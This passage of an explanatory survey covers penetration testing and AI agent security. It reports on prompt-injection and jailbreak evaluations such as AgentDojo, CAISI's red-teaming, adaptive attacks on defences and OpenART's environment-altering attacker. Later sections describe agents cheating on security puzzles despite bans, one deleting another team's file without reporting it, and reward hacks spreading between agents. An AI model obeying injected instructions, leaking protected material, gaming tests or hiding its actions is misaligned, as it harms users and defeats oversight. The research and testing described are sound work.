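For each weakness, the defender has a measure that removes it everywhere. Ending password reuse closes the first and third routes but leaves the warehouse route open. Each of the other two measures also leaves one route open, but any two measures together close all three. Any pair of measures is therefore a minimum hitting set, a set of the smallest possible size that contains at least one item from every row of the table.

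By Menger's theorem, when links are separate, the smallest number of blocks equals the largest number of routes with nothing in common. The two numbers differ here. Every pair of routes shares a weakness, so the largest number with nothing in common is one, but one measure is not enough to block every route. The defender therefore can't use the shortcut that made the railway calculation fast and easy to check.

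Jha and colleagues proved that finding the smallest set of atomic attacks to remove is equivalent to the minimum hitting set problem, with the graph as a compact list of the routes. Choosing the fewest measures that remove those attacks is also a hitting set problem. The yes-or-no versions of these problems, such as "Are five measures enough?", are NP-complete.

A problem is in the class NP if a computer can quickly check a proposed solution that shows the answer is yes. "Quickly" means the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. A problem is NP-complete if it is in NP and every other problem in NP can be quickly translated into it, so a fast method for one NP-complete problem would give a fast method for every problem in NP. Nobody has a method known to be fast on every case of an NP-complete problem.

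A computer can easily check a proposed set of measures. It deletes the arrows that the measures close and checks whether the intruder can still reach the goal, which takes time proportional to the size of the graph. But there can be too many sets to check. With 20 possible measures there are about a million sets, and a computer can try them all, but with 60 there are more than a quintillion (10¹⁸).

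A defender choosing among 60 measures might settle for a small set that may not be the smallest. The greedy method that Jha and colleagues suggest repeatedly picks the measure that closes the most remaining routes. Suppose there are six routes, and measure X closes routes 1 to 3, Y closes 4 to 6, and Z closes 2 to 5. The greedy method picks Z first because it closes four routes. It then needs X for route 1 and Y for route 6, so it uses three measures when X and Y would have been enough. If no measure closes more than 100 routes, the greedy set is at most about 5.2 times as large as the smallest one.

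### Scope, time and starting access

Before a test begins, the organisation and the testers agree on which systems and methods it covers (its scope) and what the testers may do to those systems (its rules of engagement). The Michigan students were not allowed to break into buildings, deceive staff or exploit administrative procedures. Karger and Schell had to avoid doing real harm, so they kept their attack programs encrypted when not in use and locked the documents in a safe approved for top-secret papers. Such limits are sensible, but a real intruder may ignore them. A test that excludes deception provides no evidence about whether a convincing phone call would get someone a password.

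The testers' starting position matters as much. The lecture notes for UC Davis' *ECS 153A, Computer & Information Security & Privacy I* (2026) list three possibilities: the testers don't know the system, know it but have no authorised access, or know it and have an account. Starting with an account saves time for testers who want to study what a dishonest employee could do. But it skips a layer of defence, as the slides for UC Davis' *ECS 235A, Computer and Information Security* (2025) point out, so the test gives little evidence of whether an outsider could get that far.

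Weissman advises agreeing in advance on when to stop. The testers might stop after finding a set number of flaws, after a set time, or after reaching a dummy target. Most often they stop when the money runs out. He also warns that the work is exhausting and that a team becomes less productive after about six months.

Testers who are asked to reach a target may find fewer flaws. A team that gets in on the first day may spend the rest of the week showing how much it can steal. Weissman would rather the team spent that time looking for more flaws. But some clients need a demonstration, and Weissman says that testers have used break-ins as "shock therapy" for sceptical managers.

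### What a break-in proves, and what a failure leaves open

A successful entry shows that someone with the tester's starting access can get in. It does not show how many other routes exist, and an intruder who starts with less access might not be able to do the same. After the Multics test, a story spread that Karger and Schell had succeeded only because they had special access. They replied that they had used no privileged accounts on the MIT system, and that any user there could read the source code. If the story had been true, the flaws would still have been real, but the test would have shown only what a privileged insider could do.

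A successful break-in also puts an upper limit on the effort an intruder needs. The Multics test showed that breaking in did not require a team of experts working for several years.

A failed attempt shows only that the particular team failed to find a flaw, as Karger and Schell write in their 2002 commentary. It therefore does not set a matching lower limit. Another team might know about a similar system or try a different part of the network. Some weaknesses are almost impossible to find by trying inputs. One trap door that Karger and Schell planted at MIT opened only for someone who supplied a secret 72-bit key. A tester who tried a billion keys a second would need about 150,000 years to try them all.

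Failed attempts can still be useful if the testers record what they tried. A list of 400 proposed flaws, with the reason for rejecting each, is more useful to the client than a report that two weeks of testing found nothing, because it shows what the team has ruled out and lets the next team start elsewhere. The UC Davis slides similarly say that a study's usefulness comes from its documentation and conclusions, not from whether the testers got in.

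### Human and AI testers

AI agents can now carry out much of this work. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025) tested ten security professionals and seven AI agents on a live university network with about 8,000 machines. Six of the agents already existed, and the researchers built the seventh, ARTEMIS, which divides the work among several AI agents and checks their findings. ARTEMIS came second overall, ahead of nine of the ten professionals. It found nine valid flaws, and 82% of its submissions were valid. Most of the existing agents did worse than most of the professionals.

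Using a live network makes the test realistic, but nobody knows how many flaws the network had. The results allow a comparison between testers, but they don't show whether nine flaws were most of the total or a small fraction. ARTEMIS was good at working through many machines systematically and following several leads at once. The agents raised more false alarms than the people and struggled with programs that required clicking through a graphical interface.

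In late 2025, the security companies Irregular and Wiz tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on a known total of ten challenges, each based on a real incident and containing a hidden "flag" that proved success. According to SC Media's *AI agents solve 9 of 10 web security CTF challenges*, all three models solved the same nine when the researchers directed them to one website at a time. When the researchers gave them all the sites together and asked for all ten flags, the models did worse, and each success typically cost 2 to 2.5 times as much. The agents jumped from site to site and seldom followed a promising lead far enough.

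All three models failed the same challenge even with direction. The way in was through secrets left in public code repositories, but the agents ignored the repositories and kept attacking the company's systems. A human tester recognised the dead ends and looked elsewhere. In a separate investigation of a real incident, an agent made about 500 tool calls in an hour without finding the cause, which a human analyst found in about five minutes.

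These three models are more than a year old, so the size of the gap is probably out of date. The comparison is still useful because the directed and broad tasks used the same models and flaws and differed only in scope. An agent's score on directed tasks can therefore overstate how well it would search a whole network, which also requires deciding which lead to follow.

### Whether cheap testing covers more

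In the university study, some versions of ARTEMIS cost $18 an hour, compared with $60 for a professional. A budget of $6,000 pays for 100 hours of a professional's time, or 45 seconds for each of the 8,000 machines. The same budget pays for about 333 hours of the agent's time, or two and a half minutes per machine. If testers stop because the money runs out, the lower rate would let them cover more of the network and check the 600 proposed flaws that Weissman's typical team never reaches.

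Repeating a test improves coverage only if the agent sometimes succeeds. On three of the Irregular and Wiz challenges, the models succeeded in between 30% and 60% of runs. If runs are independent, five attempts at the hardest have an 83% chance of at least one success and cost about $10, at around $2 a run. On the repository challenge, more runs would have helped only if one of them had tried a different approach. The hardware program that Karger and Schell ran had the same limitation. Its 69,000 attempts repeated the same 22 tests, and the two officers found the important flaw while experimenting with the program.

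Irregular and Wiz recommend that people choose the direction and AI agents carry out the work. This would help with a challenge like the repositories, as long as the person thinks to look there. People also have to find the false alarms. If 18% of an agent's 1,000 reports are wrong, someone has to check all 1,000 to find the 180 false ones.

Intruders can also run agents cheaply. If an agent finds a flaw in 30% of runs, an organisation that tests once has a 70% chance of missing it, while an intruder who tries five times will probably get in.

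## Attackers test AI agents with fixed, adaptive and changing scenarios

An AI agent that tests a company's network reads web pages, files and messages that other people wrote, and any of them may contain instructions meant for the agent. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker plants such instructions in material that an agent will read while working for someone else. For example, a user might ask an assistant to summarise the day's email when one message contains an instruction to send the user's files to the attacker. If the assistant obeys, the attacker gets the files without logging in to the user's account. In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user, who tries to get a model to do something its developer forbids.

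According to CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (2025), the weakness arises because developers generally have to combine their trusted instructions with outside data in a single input, and attackers exploit the lack of separation between the two. CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is part of NIST and was called the US AI Safety Institute when it did this work in January 2025.

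### A fixed test suite

AgentDojo, a test suite from researchers at ETH Zurich, simulates four settings: an office workspace, a travel service, the messaging program Slack and a bank. Each setting gives the agent tools, such as one for sending email. Every scenario pairs a legitimate user task with an "injection task" that the attacker wants done. The attacker's instructions are in data that the agent reads while working on the user's task.

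Testers can score task completion, which is the share of user tasks that the agent finishes, and the attack success rate, which is the share of scenarios in which it carries out the attacker's injection task. An agent can do both in the same scenario, for example by booking the user's flight and also sending the attacker a copy of the user's passport. Testers need both scores because an agent that never does anything has an attack success rate of zero, even though it is useless to the user.

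A fixed suite is cheap to run and easy to repeat, and it lets a developer compare two models on identical attacks. But each attack is planned in advance and doesn't change in response to the model. If the developer trains the model to ignore a certain phrasing, every attack that depends on it fails. An adaptive attacker, who changes method after seeing how the target responds, can look for another phrasing.

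### New attacks on the same model

CAISI measured the difference on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at the time one of the models most resistant to AgentDojo's attacks. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then held a red-teaming exercise to build attacks for this model. The red teamers developed the attacks on a random subset of the office tasks and tested them on held-out tasks. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time.

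Because the model was the same in both tests, the rise from 11% to 81% shows how much the older attacks had missed. The results on the held-back tasks show that the red teamers had found a general weakness, not just a trick that suited a few tasks. The attacks also worked in the other three settings, though nobody had designed them for those settings.

CAISI also looked at five injection tasks separately. They ranged from sending a harmless email to copying the user's largest files, deleting the originals and demanding a ransom. The attacks succeeded 57% of the time on average, but much more often on some tasks than others. A low success rate for the ransom task may still matter more than a high one for the harmless email. When CAISI tried each attack 25 times, the average rose to 80%. If every attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, at least one of the 25 would almost always succeed,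 so the agent must have resisted some tasks much more consistently than others.

### Twelve defences against adaptive attackers

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) did the same for 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. The papers introducing most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero. Some of the defences add wording to the model's instructions, and some train the model on examples of attacks. Others filter the model's inputs or outputs with a separate detector, or run a check that the attacker is not supposed to know about.

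The attackers repeatedly proposed attacks, scored the results and used the most promising attacks to produce the next batch. Programs did this in several ways, such as having a language model rewrite earlier attempts. More than 500 people did it by hand in an online competition.

Two of the defences that add wording let through as few as 1% of the fixed attacks, but the adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time against both. The attack success rate against a defence that trains the model rose from 2% with fixed attacks to 96% with the adaptive search. The most resistant detector, PIGuard, let through 71% of the adaptive attacks.

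Knowing how a defence works can help an attacker get past it. A defence called MELON runs the agent a second time with a different request and raises an alarm if the agent repeats an action from the first run, since that action probably came from outside text and not from the user. An automated search succeeded against MELON 76% of the time with no knowledge of the defence and 95% of the time with full knowledge of its design.

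Nasr and colleagues follow a long-standing rule in computer security by assuming that the attacker knows the design and has ample resources, although few real attackers may have so much computing power or such detailed knowledge. In their view, a defence that can be broken with a day's work on rented hardware is not secure. This is a good reason not to rely on any of the 12 defences alone, but one that turns a five-minute attack into a week's work could still deter most attackers. They did not set out to measure how hard each defence was to break. They recommend detectors as a limited part of a broader defence, because detectors stop unsophisticated attacks.

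On a selected subset of scenarios, the automated search succeeded in 69%, while the human participants, as a group, succeeded in all of them. A developer whose defence survives an automated attack therefore cannot assume that it would survive attacks by many people. The result does not show that a typical person would beat the program, because it compares one program with hundreds of people. Nasr and colleagues conclude that an evaluation can at most "fail to prove that the defense is broken".

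### Two public competitions

The company Gray Swan has run two large competitions in which members of the public attack AI agents for prizes. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) covers the one held in March and April 2025. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models in 44 simulated scenarios, and more than 62,000 attempts succeeded. Participants got every model to carry out every type of forbidden behaviour they targeted.

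The published attack success rates were 5.7% for direct attacks, where the attacker talks to the agent, 27.1% for indirect attacks and 12.7% overall. Yet 62,000 successes in 1.8 million attempts is only about 3.4%. The published overall rate is probably higher because the organisers define it as successes per user session, and a participant can make many attempts in one session. Success rates from two tests can therefore differ because of how they were calculated, even if the agents are equally secure.

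Zou and colleagues then selected 4,700 of the successful attacks and tried them on 19 models, including two that had not been in the competition. With one attempt per behaviour, the attacks succeeded on 20% to 60% of the behaviours, depending on the model. With ten attempts, they succeeded on nearly all of the behaviours for most models. Because each attack had already worked on at least one model, the results measure how well existing attacks transfer to other models, not how quickly a new attacker would find one that works.

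The second competition covered only indirect attacks. In most scenarios, the agent now had to do what the attacker wanted and then give the user a final answer that didn't reveal it. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) points out that users tend to read only that answer, because the full record of an agent's actions is long and complicated. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios, and 8,648 succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

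Even the lowest of these rates would give an attacker about five successes in 1,000 attempts. The participants also didn't seem to be running out of ideas, since successful attacks on each model kept rising roughly in line with the number of attempts. Dziemian and colleagues call their results an upper bound on how vulnerable the agents are within a single turn, because participants could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to trigger. Real attackers usually know less, but the rates also include failed experiments by beginners, so a skilled attacker with the same information could do better.

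CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that attacks that worked on the more robust models often worked on the weaker ones too, but seldom the other way round. A tester with little time is therefore better off collecting attacks that have worked on a robust model.

### Newer models in 2026

Newer models resist known attacks better. The Italian research institute AI4I (2026) tested Claude Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 against automated jailbreaks. Fixed disguises, such as ciphers and role-play, worked at most 0.2% of the time in roughly 50,000 attempts against each model. Nearly all the confirmed jailbreaks came from a program that rewrote its request after each refusal, and most of these took only one or two rewrites.

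Results for prompt injection have improved as well. Anthropic said in June 2026 that its Mythos 5 model had the best result yet on Gray Swan's prompt-injection benchmark. In a coding test with 200 attempts per scenario, adaptive attacks had a success rate of 0.41% against Fable 5 and 2.09% against Opus 4.8, according to Digital Applied's (2026) summary of Anthropic's technical report on Fable 5.

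A model can be far easier to attack in one setting than in another. VentureBeat compared two results for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and at least one of 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time. With safeguards, the success rate over 200 attempts fell to 57.1%. A company that read only the coding result could badly underestimate the risk of letting the same model click through web pages.

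A success rate also doesn't measure how many different weaknesses the attacker found. An attacker could succeed in 90 tests out of 100 by using one weakness 90 times. *SIRAJ* (Zhou, Elgohary and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that first generates tests covering many harmful outcomes and many sequences of tool use, then makes each test harder to resist by using a record of what the agent did last time. The first step covered about 2.5 times as many kinds of harmful outcome as the comparison methods.

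### A fixed task in a changing environment

In *OpenART Arena* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, August 2026), the attacker can change much more than one message. The system, OpenART, gives an agent a harmless office task and changes the agent's surroundings round after round, while the task and the safety rule stay the same.

In one example, an operations manager wants a weekly report on changes to a cloud-computing platform. The agent has to gather records from several places, write the report and publish it. Some of the files contain confidential material, and the safety rule is that none of it may be made public. The agent never sees this rule and has to recognise confidential material for itself, because under OpenART's instructions for generating scenarios, the task description can't warn the agent or name the protected files.

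In each round, the attacker, a language model, proposes changes to the environment. A filter discards changes to anything the attacker has no permission to alter. The agent then carries out the original task in the altered environment, and an evaluator scores the result. The attacker stores the score and uses it to choose the next changes. It has no access to the internals of the agent's model, and the attacker and agent run in separate containers (isolated software environments) so that they can interact only through the permitted changes.

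The attacker may alter eight kinds of things, which Chen, Wang and colleagues call surfaces:

- files in the agent's workspace
- standing instructions, such as a project's guidance file
- skills, which are reusable written procedures
- tools on the agent's computer
- services the agent reaches through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting AI systems to other software
- the recent conversation
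- the agent's current plan
- its long-term memory

To decide what to change, the attacker draws a graph of intermediate goals, somewhat like the attack graphs that penetration testers use. Unlike in an ordinary graph, an arrow can start at several points, because a change may be useless until two others are in place. The attacker picks a path through the graph and turns each step into a change to the environment. It also keeps an archive of its best attacks of each kind, so it can reuse parts of a successful attack without making every new one a copy of it.

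### The best score in K rounds

The search tries to maximise

J = E[max(Y₁, Y₂, …, Y_K)],

where Yₜ is the evaluator's score in round t, K is the number of rounds the attacker may use, and E is the expected value, or the average over many repetitions of the whole search. The attacker is therefore trying to get one very good round. Suppose that over four rounds one method scores 0.5 every time, and another scores 0, 0, 1 and 0. The first has the higher average, 0.5 against 0.25. The second has the higher maximum, 1 against 0.5, so the search prefers it.

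The attacker learns from improvements in the best score so far. If the first three rounds score 0.2, 0.1 and 0.5, the improvements are 0.2, 0 and 0.3. OpenART divides each improvement among the steps that led to it, and the attacker becomes more likely to choose those steps again.

The maximum is suitable for testing a safety claim, because a single leak refutes the claim, but not for estimating how often an agent would leak in ordinary use, because it ignores the failed rounds. It can only rise or stay the same as K increases. The paper gives no value for K, so readers cannot tell from its success rates whether an attacker would need three rounds or 300.

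### What the attacks achieved

OpenART has 10,513 scenarios in 50 areas of work. Chen, Wang and colleagues tested 15 agents, such as Claude Code and Codex, each with five different language models, for 75 configurations in all. An attack counted as successful only if the automatic evaluator and a second language model both confirmed it. Overall, 85.0% of attacks succeeded.

| Language model | Original tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded |
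|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 92.0% | 88.5% |
| GLM-5.2 | 85.0% | 87.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 82.9% | 94.7% |
| Qwen-3.7-Max | 80.8% | 94.6% |
| All five | 87.4% | 85.0% |

The model that was best at the original tasks was also the hardest to attack, so its lower attack success rate is not a sign that it failed to complete tasks. Failure to complete tasks is a more plausible explanation for Aider, the agent with the lowest attack success rate, because it also completed the fewest tasks with every model. The choice of agent mattered even with the same model. Model and task completion together accounted for 91.3% of the variation in attack success, and adding the agent raised this to 98.9%.

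Adaptive attacks on Opus 4.8 had a 2.09% success rate in Anthropic's coding test. This is consistent with OpenART's higher rate because OpenART's attacker has more access. A stranger who sends an email controls only that email, whereas OpenART's attacker can rewrite the agent's guidance files, tools and, in some configurations, memory, and can keep trying. The higher rate is more relevant to an intruder who already controls part of the agent's workspace, or a dishonest colleague who shares it.

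The scenarios are also much longer than those in earlier tests. The median scenario takes 97 tool calls, compared with 2 in AgentDojo, according to the same paper. Length can hide the connection between an attack and its result. In 10,000 runs, the agent took a median of 37 actions between first reading altered material and first producing an unsafe output. Someone who checked each action separately could easily approve all the actions in between.

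In one run, Opus 4.8 followed the same plan for a weekly report in two successive environments. The plan was to fill in a template at a certain location. The agent passed the test in the first environment. The attacker then changed the template at that location and added a file linking confidential records to the template's sections, and the agent published protected material. A reviewer who read only the plan could not have distinguished the safe outcome from the unsafe one.

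Chen, Wang and colleagues compared an attacker who could change the whole environment with one who had the same budget but could change only the standing instructions. In the tests with GPT-5.5, they sorted the scenarios into five groups by complexity, measured by either the number of tool calls or the longest chain of steps that depend on one another. Depending on the measure, the first attacker's success rate was 1.8 to 2.7 percentage points higher in the simplest group and 17.2 to 17.6 points higher in the most complex.

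This is good evidence that short tests understate the danger from an attacker who can change many things. It is weaker evidence that length itself is the cause, because longer scenarios usually also have more files to alter and more places to leak. Another comparison, with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, shows that most of the benefit came from changing the workspace files. That alone succeeded 92.5% of the time, compared with 94.7% for the full attack and 81.6% for changing only the standing instructions. A defender with limited time might therefore start with the files.

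### OpenART and DTap

The closest comparison is *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which provides working imitations of more than 50 environments, including Gmail, PayPal and Slack. A separate AI agent attacks through the prompt, tools, skills, the environment or several of these at once. Like OpenART's attacker, this agent uses feedback from failed attempts to improve its next one.

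| | DTap | OpenART |
|---|---|---|
| Areas of work | 14 | 50 |
| Median tool calls per task | 15 | 97 |
| Longest chain of dependent steps (median) | 2 | 32 |
| What the attacker can change | Prompt, tools, skills, environment | Eight surfaces |
| What counts as failure | More than 4,000 malicious goals | Private material in a public output |
| When the attack adapts | While the developers build the benchmark | While the attacker tests each agent |

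The complexity figures come from OpenART's developers, who made their scenarios long on purpose. They suggested 60 to 100 steps for the longer tasks in their instructions to the scenario generator. The median of 97 therefore reflects the test's design, not the usual length of office tasks.

DTap's published benchmark is a fixed suite of attacks developed with the help of an adaptive attacker. Its developers optimised each attack against a stand-in agent, had people review it, and then used it to test other agents. Every agent faces the same attacks, which makes the results easy to compare, but the attacks cannot adapt to a new agent's weaknesses. OpenART's attacker can adapt to each agent, but the agents then face different tests, so their results are harder to compare.

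DTap covers far more kinds of harm. Its scenarios include unauthorised payments, mass deletion of files and the installation of malware, and its judges inspect the environment afterwards to see whether the harm occurred. This matters because some agents carried out a harmful action and then refused the request in their final message, which a judge reading only that message would have counted as a successful defence.

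The two tests also produced different safety rankings. Claude Code was the most robust agent in DTap, although attacks still succeeded more than 25% of the time. In OpenART, attacks on Claude Code succeeded 89.7% of the time on average across the five models, the second-highest rate of the 15 agents. The agents ran on different language models in the two tests, which may explain some of the difference. It would be unwise to choose an agent based on either ranking without checking which harms and attackers that ranking covers.

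### How open-ended OpenART is

The subtitle of the OpenART paper describes its method as "open-ended environment evolution". The environment is open-ended in one respect, because the attacker can write anything in a file and nobody could list every combination of files it might produce.

In other respects the environment is closed. The attacker can work only through the eight surfaces. Each agent in the study exposed between five and seven of them, and only two agents let the attacker alter the plan. The attacker cannot phone the user, bribe an administrator or exploit software of a kind the developers left out. The services are simulated, and the tasks come from a pre-existing catalogue of tools.

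Chen, Wang and colleagues have good reason to keep the task and the safety rule fixed. If the attacker could change the rule, it could win by redefining success, and we would learn nothing about the agent from a high score. If it could change the task, it could just ask for something harmful. With both fixed, each successful attack is a counterexample to the same claim. The limit on surfaces is harder to justify in this way, since a real attacker who found a ninth surface would use it. But without some limit, the developers could not have run the same kind of test on 15 agents.

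The test's biggest limitation is its evaluator, which checks only for leaks. The developers put markers in the confidential files, and the evaluator searches for those markers in reports, uploads and other public outputs. A human audit found that 99.3% of a sample of these evaluators worked correctly, meaning that they detected the leaks they were written to detect. An agent would still pass if it deleted a customer database or paid a false invoice without publishing a marker. DTap could catch both, because it has scenarios about deletion and payment.

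A leak can go undetected if the agent paraphrases the sensitive information. In one of the paper's case studies, GPT-5.5 summarised sensitive information in its first run but reproduced none of the markers, and both the evaluator and the second language model recorded that the attack had failed. The attacker then altered the environment, and in a later run the agent copied material from seven of eight categories of protected records into public reports. OpenART counted only the later run as a breach, although a customer whose details appeared in the first summary might consider that a breach too.

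## AI agents that find their own way round a block

OpenART's attacker had to alter an agent's surroundings to make it break a rule. An agent may also break a rule without any attacker, because the rule keeps it from reaching its goal.

### The nearest unblocked strategy

Some AI systems are optimisers, which search for the option that scores highest on some measure. If a developer forbids an optimiser's best option, the optimiser may next choose the most similar option that the rule doesn't cover. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an article about AI alignment, gives the example of an AI meant to make people happy.

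At first, the AI tells jokes and helps landladies take out the rubbish. When its programmers make it more capable, it thinks of giving people heroin. They notice in time and subtract 100 points from the score of any event in which the AI gives someone heroin, so it switches to cocaine. When they ban every drug on the official list, it plans to invent a new one. When they forbid it to force any psychoactive drug on anyone, it plans to build a separate machine to do so, then to pay people to do it, and then to run advertisements that persuade people to take heroin voluntarily.

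After a patch against persuasion, the AI goes back to the rubbish and all seems well. Eventually it becomes too capable for the programmers to change it against its will. It then notices that it could alter people's brains to produce extreme levels of natural opiates.

Suppose the AI scores heroin at 90, cocaine at 88 and helping with the rubbish at 10. Subtracting 100 points from heroin puts cocaine on top, because whatever made heroin score highly is also true of cocaine. Penalising both puts helping with the rubbish on top, until the AI thinks of another harmful option that scores 85. If the AI behaves well after the second penalty, that may only mean it hasn't thought of such an option yet.

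The argument depends on the environment. In noughts and crosses, a programmer who forbids the centre square can check every other square and confirm that none is nearly equivalent to it. Nobody can check every chemical or trick that might have much the same effect as heroin. The argument also assumes that the programmers can't define exactly what they want. A chess program has an exact definition of winning, so nobody has to keep patching how it evaluates positions.

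Arbital points out that businesses do something similar when a government outlaws a profitable scheme and they move to a close variant that obeys the letter of the law. Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko also did this when it designed fleets for a naval war-game tournament. The rules required each fleet to keep some of its tonnage away from the battle as fuel tenders. Eurisko used warships as tenders, so that they could change places with damaged ships at the front. The organisers made the exchange slower from 1982, but their rule changes created more loopholes than they closed. In one of these, a damaged ship sank itself to avoid slowing the fleet.

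A commenter on the Arbital article replied that the happiness AI is a poor guide to what developers will build. The commenter argued that any system that maximises an explicit goal subject to a list of exceptions looks doomed for many reasons, so reasonable people will work on other designs. The commenter had in mind AIs that choose actions their overseers would approve of. The article's writer doubted that this would avoid the problem, and expected a fully specified version of such an AI to still search for a maximum somewhere.

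### Learning from patches

Alignment researchers call a problem patch-resistant if they think most simple fixes will fail and the difficulty will reappear somewhere else. The term describes current knowledge and doesn't mean the problem is unsolvable. Someone could believe that an AI that fully understood human values would stop looking for loopholes, and still call the problem patch-resistant because nobody knows how to build that AI.

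The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong proposed using the patches as examples for an AI to learn from. Armstrong imagined a cleaning robot that knocks over a white vase. Its owner adds the rule "don't break any white vases", and the robot breaks a blue one, then a red one. The owner could have the robot work out what such rules have in common and conclude that it shouldn't break vases, rather than add a rule for every colour. Armstrong hoped that a varied enough set of patches would let an AI infer quite different prohibitions, such as one against imprisoning small children.

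One argument for this hope is that a rule against breaking any vase is simpler than a rule against breaking only white vases, so training may favour the general rule. But the simplest rule that fits the examples can be the wrong one. If people reward an AI by pressing a button, "get people to press the button" may fit its experience better than any rule about vases. Armstrong raised a version of this worry, that the AI might learn to manipulate the person writing the patches.

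Another objection is that the vase example makes the patches unrealistically narrow. A shopkeeper whose grandchild breaks a white vase while sweeping doesn't make a rule about white vases, but might teach a safer way to sweep. This is a fair criticism of the example, but even a sensible programmer can write a rule at the wrong level, as the Eurisko tournament's organisers did.

An Arbital article argues that learning from examples of bad behaviour is unlikely to work well, because a human-made set probably won't cover everything people care about. It favours restricting an AI to kinds of action that people have approved, rather than allowing everything outside a list of bans. Unknown routes are then forbidden by default. The drawback is that the AI can't use a good new method until somebody approves it, and people often want an agent because it can find such methods.

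### Telling agents not to cheat

Today's language models can follow a ban written in ordinary English, so a developer doesn't need a separate penalty for each unwanted action. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues, 2026) measured how well such bans work by testing 22 models on 23 security puzzles, each with a hidden flag to find. The agents had internet access, so they could look for published solutions.

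Each model attempted every puzzle under three sets of instructions. The first didn't mention cheating. The standard version told the agent to solve the puzzle legitimately, without searching online for the answer or reading it from the test system. The severe version described these forbidden actions in more detail and threatened automatic failure. The researchers used a language model, a pattern-matching program and human reviewers to check every run for attempts to cheat, including failed attempts.

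| Instructions | Runs with attempted cheating | Searched online for the answer | Looked in the test system | Puzzles solved honestly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mention of cheating | 33.0% | 161 runs | 15 runs | 26.1% |
| Standard ban | 18.6% | 76 runs | 29 runs | 36.0% |
| Severe ban | 8.5% | 25 runs | 20 runs | 34.4% |

The standard ban has slightly fewer runs because Kouremetis and colleagues excluded one model's results.

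Many agents that cheated could have solved the puzzles honestly. Without a ban, Claude Opus 4.8 found 19 flags but cheated on 11 of them. With the standard ban, it found 20 without cheating.

Seven models looked for answers in the test system only under the severe ban, and Kouremetis and colleagues suggest that the ban may have redirected some of the cheating. The evidence is weak. Between the first and last conditions, online searches for answers fell by 136 runs, while searches of the test system rose by only five. Each model also attempted each puzzle just once per condition, and results varied considerably by chance, with success or failure on a puzzle changing between conditions 18.9% of the time even when no cheating occurred.

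Both bans also forbade agents to look in the test system, so an agent that looked there was breaking a rule it had read rather than using an unblocked route. In seven runs under the severe ban, the model mentioned the rule before breaking it. Better wording might have reduced the rule-breaking further, but the researchers recommend closing the routes, for example by disabling internet access and using unpublished puzzles.

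Newer models vary widely in how often they cheat. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, compares 20 models by the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. The rate was 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports a rate of 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

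The scenarios cover 11 environments, and Gray Swan repeated each variant five times. Gray Swan counts an agent as cheating if it tampers with the scorer, crosses a boundary, or reaches a goal in a way that defeats the goal's purpose. In one example Faisal describes, an agent had to free up space in a storage area shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting the deletion.

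A low average cheating rate doesn't guarantee a low rate on every task. An agent could average 0.8% across 25 scenarios by cheating in 20% of runs in one scenario and never in the other 24. A company whose work resembled that scenario would see the agent cheat one time in five.

### A rejected cheat can still spread

An agent can learn a way round a block from another agent instead of discovering one itself. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, most of them running GPT-5.6 Luna. Reward hacking means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading.

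Each agent received a programming problem in which one test expected a wrong answer, so no correct program could pass every test. The instructions forbade agents to write code that just returned the expected answers for particular tests, and told them to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent could therefore pass every test only by cheating.

Only 7% of agents cheated when working alone. Others worked in teams and could read a shared record of their teammates' submissions, which showed whether each had been accepted. Among agents who saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Telling agents that the system accepted any code that passed the visible tests led 30 of 68 to cheat without an example.

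Vaid then had an AI reviewer read the submissions, and it approved only one of 172 cheats. Nearly all the cheats were labelled as rejected in the record, but the 172 agents that saw them next still cheated 59 times (34%). In another experiment, copying fell from 96% to 68% when agents read one line about an audit that had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater.

Agents were far less likely to copy a rejected cheat than an accepted one, but a third of them still cheated, even though the reviewer had caught almost every case. Vaid's conclusion that rejection offers little protection is therefore slightly too strong. Agents probably learn from the record both that cheating is allowed and how to do it. A rejection removes the permission but leaves working code that any agent trying to pass can copy. Vaid suggests testing whether deleting rejected cheats from the record would stop the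 spread.

Warnings from honest agents helped more when they came early. When a cheat had no label, a warning in the team chat reduced the number of cheaters from 54 to 18 out of 84. In a separate comparison, 20% of agents cheated after a warning about an unlabelled cheat, and 82% cheated after the same warning about an accepted cheat.

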